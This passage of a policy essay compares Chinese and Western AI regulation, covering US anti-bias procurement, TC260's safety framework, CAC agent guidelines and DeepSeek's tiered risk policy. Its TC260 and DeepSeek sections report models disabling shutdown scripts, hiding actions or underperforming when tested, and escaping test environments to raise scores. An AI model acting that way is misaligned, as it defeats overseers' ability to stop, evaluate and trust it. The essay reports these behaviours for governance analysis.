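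The American measures do not punish users, but Chinese authorities do. In 2023, police in Gansu province detained a man accused of using ChatGPT to write false reports of a train crash. European countries can prosecute people who publish illegal material, whether or not a chatbot wrote it. Grok complicates the distinction between a model's developer and whoever publishes its output, because it posted its answers publicly from an account its developer controlled.

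### A buyer's choice or pressure on every model

Supporters of the order can argue that any customer may specify what it wants to buy. An agency that answers questions from the public has good reason to reject a chatbot that favours one party, just as it could reject a slow or inaccurate one. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), holding that the government may define the programme it funds but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it.

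Critics reply that the government is trying to influence the models everyone uses. The four advocacy groups described the order and the ban on Claude as a concerted effort to use federal spending to pressure AI companies. Trump encouraged that reading when he signed the order and urged "all American companies" to join in rejecting "poisonous Marxism" in technology (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

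The wording partly supports the critics. The order covers how developers build a model, and GSA's clause covers how contractors train and configure it. A developer can write a separate system prompt for federal customers at almost no cost, but training a separate model for them is expensive, so a change made in training will probably affect all users.

The contract money alone looks too small to force such a change. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave four leading developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the full amount would be 0.4% of a year's revenue. The pressure is greater if a company also fears investigations, export controls or public attacks from the president, and by late 2026 Anthropic had experienced at least two of these.

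OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the order, which fits the critics' account. But Anthropic said it had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, and both companies had commercial reasons to act. Westwood and colleagues found that Republicans became slightly more interested in using the models when the answers were more neutral, so a company hoping to sell to the whole country might have made the same changes without the order.

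## Whether the Chinese and Western regimes are converging

By late 2026, American officials had written rules about the political content of chatbots, and Chinese officials had written about AI systems that escape human control. Each side had taken up part of the other's subject. Whether the two regimes are converging depends on which part of a regime one looks at:

- In the risks named, they converge if official documents on both sides list the same dangers.
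- In the instruments used, they converge if both sides rely on the same tools, such as capability tests and company safety frameworks.
- In the duties that bind, they converge if the same conduct would break the law in both places.

A committee can name a new risk by publishing a document, and a company can copy a foreign instrument without asking its government. Only a regulator or legislature can impose a new duty, usually over somebody's objections, so a new duty is much better evidence than either that a regime has changed.

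### The risks named

Official Chinese writing on loss of control over AI has developed across the three versions of TC260's framework. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, released on 9 September 2024, presented loss of control as a distant possibility. According to a Reuters article in The Straits Times, the committee could not rule out that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control.

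In version 2.0, a year later, TC260 added that such a system might appear after a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a governance principle. According to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

By version 3.0, in September 2026, TC260 was reporting that some of this behaviour had already happened. Citing industry reports, it says that some models ignored shutdown instructions and changed or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others recognised that they were being tested and hid their actions or deliberately performed worse. Some broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety tests harder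 to trust. Its preface adds that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction outrun human foresight and control.

TC260 lists these behaviours among the flaws of models themselves, in the same group as invented facts and unreliable safeguards. Its principles include prompt action against risks to "human survival and development", as well as risks to national security and the public interest. DigiChina's doubt about what Chinese officials mean by "controllability" is much less persuasive here, because a model that disables its own shutdown script is out of control in the sense Western safety researchers use.

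Some differences remain. TC260 still warns that bad training data and malicious prompts can lead a model to produce illegal information, and it lists other countries' export controls as a threat to the supply chain. Chinese officials also tend to see the most immediate danger as coming from abroad. The Straits Times reports that the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that American models such as Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. That fear gives China more reason to improve its network defences than to test Chinese models.

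#### Guidance, guidelines and a law that does not exist yet

The framework is still not law, although 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that a CAC technical centre helped prepare it. In an interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said regulators could use the framework as a yardstick for judging companies, even though it is not compulsory.

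That is plausible, since companies already treat the recommended standard for filing as nearly compulsory. But when TC260 drafted the national version of that standard, it left out an earlier warning about weapons and self-replicating AI, which is a reason for doubt.

The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies jointly issued in May 2026 are more specific than the framework. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at discovering, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

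Regulating what an AI agent does is a real change from regulating what a chatbot writes, because an agent can delete a database without producing any forbidden text. But under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only statutes, regulations and formal departmental rules can create penalties. Officials can use lower-level guidelines to decide what to look for, but to punish a company they must rely on a penalty in some other law.

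A general AI law could supply such penalties. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation. But research is an early stage, and the government has not yet published a draft.

The Chinese and Western regimes have largely converged in the risks they name, most likely because both draw on the same evidence. The breakouts that TC260 describes closely resemble those that American companies disclosed in the summer of 2026.

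### DeepSeek's risk policy

The clearest sign of convergence in instruments came from a company, DeepSeek, which published its 12-page "DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary" on its website on 3 December 2026. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) quotes the company describing it as an internal framework. The document covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

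程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives a detailed account of how the policy works. DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a particular release channel reduce the risk enough. They then place the model in one of three tiers, separately for each of the four risks:

| Tier | How the model compares with others | What DeepSeek needs before publishing weights |
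|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the frontier | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards and approval from the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek's red-line analysis examines how close the remaining risk comes to a level the company considers unacceptable. If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

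DeepSeek decides separately whether to release a model's weights and whether to offer the model online, so a model might appear in its app while the weights stay private. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek tests a model without the online service's protective filters before publishing its weights. For L2 models, DeepSeek also prioritizes safeguards that still work after release. Removing hazardous material from the training data would qualify, but a filter on the company's own servers would not.

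A company has thus written its own rule for weights published without a service, the main gap in China's provider-based rules.

The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* adds that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases. That separation is useful, but the committee includes people whose job is to ship products, and nobody outside the company can overrule it.

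#### Tiers that move with the competition

DeepSeek defines its tiers by comparison with other companies' models, so a model's tier can change while the model stays the same. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a biology test, the best closed model scores 80, and a new DeepSeek model scores 65. The DeepSeek model is in L2. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. (The policy relies on expert judgment instead of a single score, but the logic is the same.)

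The best defence of this design is that DeepSeek adds little danger by publishing a model weaker than one anybody can already download. The EU's Code of Practice makes a similar exception in its rules on securing weights. But the strongest public model may be public only because its developer was careless, in which case that one release weakens the standard for everyone who uses the same rule.

DeepSeek partly addresses this problem. For each harm it identifies, it records the likelihood and severity, the sources of uncertainty, how much the release would add to existing risk, and how much it would add cumulatively. The cumulative figure could show that ten releases together create a serious risk even if each adds almost none. But the policy requires the stricter red-line analysis only from L2 upward.

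DeepSeek's current flagship, V4 Pro 0813, would probably not have reached L2, since Concordia AI found it less dangerous than the best open-weight models in all five areas it tested. According to 刘, the tiers compare capabilities, so the model's attempts to rewrite its shutdown script would not have moved it up a tier. DeepSeek could still hold back an L1 model that failed its safety assessment, and V4 Pro raises some concern. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that, in an earlier test, the American research group FAR.AI found the model's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

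L3 may also rarely apply, because Chinese models usually trail the frontier by some months. However, TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek classifies each risk separately and ignores overall rankings. A model that trailed on most tasks but matched the best American models at hacking would therefore be in L3 for cyberattacks.

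### Whether DeepSeek had EU law in view

DeepSeek's four risks are close to the four that every signatory to the EU's Code must assess, and further from the lists in American and Chinese rules:

| Risk | DeepSeek | EU Code | California and New York | Chinese filing standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes, if largely autonomous | Not named |
| Chemical and biological harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
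| Radiological and nuclear harm | Not named | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes | Yes | No | Forbidden content only |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |

The harmful manipulation row is the best evidence of European influence, because DeepSeek could not have taken it from SB 53. The vocabulary also looks European. DeepSeek says people call these dangers "systemic" or "frontier" risks, then chooses "systemic", the AI Act's word. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026) reports that the policy concerns risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities" (高影响力双重用途能力), and the AI Act defines systemic risk by "high-impact capabilities". DeepSeek's policy and the Code both distinguish what a model can do from what it tends to do.

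DeepSeek's promise to publish a model card with every general-purpose model is another possible link. The cards will include the model's architecture, number of parameters, release date, distribution channels and licence, and an account of its training data, all of which the AI Act requires providers to document. This evidence is weaker, since developers were publishing model cards with much of the same information before the Act existed.

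DeepSeek has a motive too, because V4-Pro may have crossed the EU's compute threshold and brought the company under the duties for systemic risk.

But DeepSeek's policy would be a poor document for showing compliance with the Code. The Code requires measurable tiers, whereas DeepSeek's depend on expert judgment, and the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins. METR (2025) drew up a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, that shares risk tiers, safety margins and staged access with DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek's tiers apply to releases, but a company that followed METR's sample would also apply its risk decision to development and internal use.

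DeepSeek also refers to a Chinese source, the red-line categories in version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The first version, from July 2025, already covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. European ideas may have reached DeepSeek through the framework, since Concordia AI knows the European debate well. In 2026 the AI Office chose Concordia AI as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on what to require of external evaluators.

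DeepSeek gives no sign that it wrote the policy for European regulators. Most likely, its staff knew the Code and wrote a general safety policy in terms that European officials would recognise. The policy falls well short of proof that DeepSeek complies with the AI Act.

### What other Chinese companies have published

DeepSeek was late by international standards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares twelve such frameworks using 65 criteria for how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The twelve companies include no mainland Chinese developers, not even Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments.

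In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed the *anquan* commitments, promising measures such as safety teams, testing and transparency. The commitments set no level of danger at which a company would hold back a model, so DeepSeek's tiers are a considerable advance on them.

Other companies have started to use outside testers. Stan reports that in November 2026 Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release. But published results are still rare. Of the nine leading Chinese developers in the SemiAnalysis survey that China Economic Review reported, DeepSeek appears to be the first to publish a policy of this kind, though another may have done so with less publicity.

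Western companies have meanwhile taken steps that DeepSeek's policy does not promise. 刘 reports that OpenAI said in November it had paused training of an internal model to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Both companies were deciding whether to build a model, while DeepSeek's main decisions are about whether to publish one. Publication is the obvious place to start for a company committed to open weights, because it cannot be undone, but restricting it does not address the risk that a model escapes during testing.

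The two regimes' instruments have therefore converged, but only partly. One major Chinese developer now has a recognisable frontier safety framework, and a few others pay for capability tests. Washington's improvised review of new models in 2026 moved the United States towards the kind of informal approval that Chinese companies have faced since 2023. Both countries have little law written specifically to support these new instruments, so either could disappear quickly. 刘 expects the real test of company promises to come when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

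### The duties that bind

Two examples show how far apart the binding rules still are. In the first, a developer trains a model above every Western compute threshold, never checks whether it can help with biological weapons, and publishes the weights without running a chatbot. In the EU, the developer has broken the AI Act's duty to evaluate the model and faces a fine. In California, it can be penalized if it has not published a framework and a transparency report, or has not followed the testing provisions in its framework. In China, it has broken no clear rule on generative AI.

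In the second example, a company's public chatbot tells users that Taiwan is an independent country. The CAC can order the company to correct the model and, in a serious case, suspend the service. No Western frontier law applies, and neither do the American and European rules on political content.

These results would have been the same for China in 2023, when the Interim Measures took effect. The Chinese government has tightened enforcement since then, but mostly against the same kinds of content. The draft export controls use measures of capability, but they would not require anyone to make a model safe.

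This test may be too legalistic for China, where companies often follow official signals long before a statute requires it. DeepSeek published its policy less than three months after TC260 released version 3.0, and outsiders don't know what officials said to the company in between. If the authorities privately expect such policies, the gap in duties is smaller than it looks. But a private expectation is hard to distinguish from voluntary choice until a company defies it. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 despite the model's weak safeguards, the authorities took no visible action.

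Western governments have not settled on binding duties either, so China has no fixed Western approach to converge with. The EU enforces duties on the most capable AI models, while American politicians still disagree about whether to ban superintelligence, license frontier models or rely mainly on disclosure.

Rivalry makes it harder for either the United States or China to adopt strict rules first. American critics of such rules warn that delays would help Chinese competitors. In China, the state-run Global Times attacked Anthropic's calls to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times. A Chinese official who wanted to delay a national champion's model over a biological risk would have to explain why an American company was free to release a similar one.
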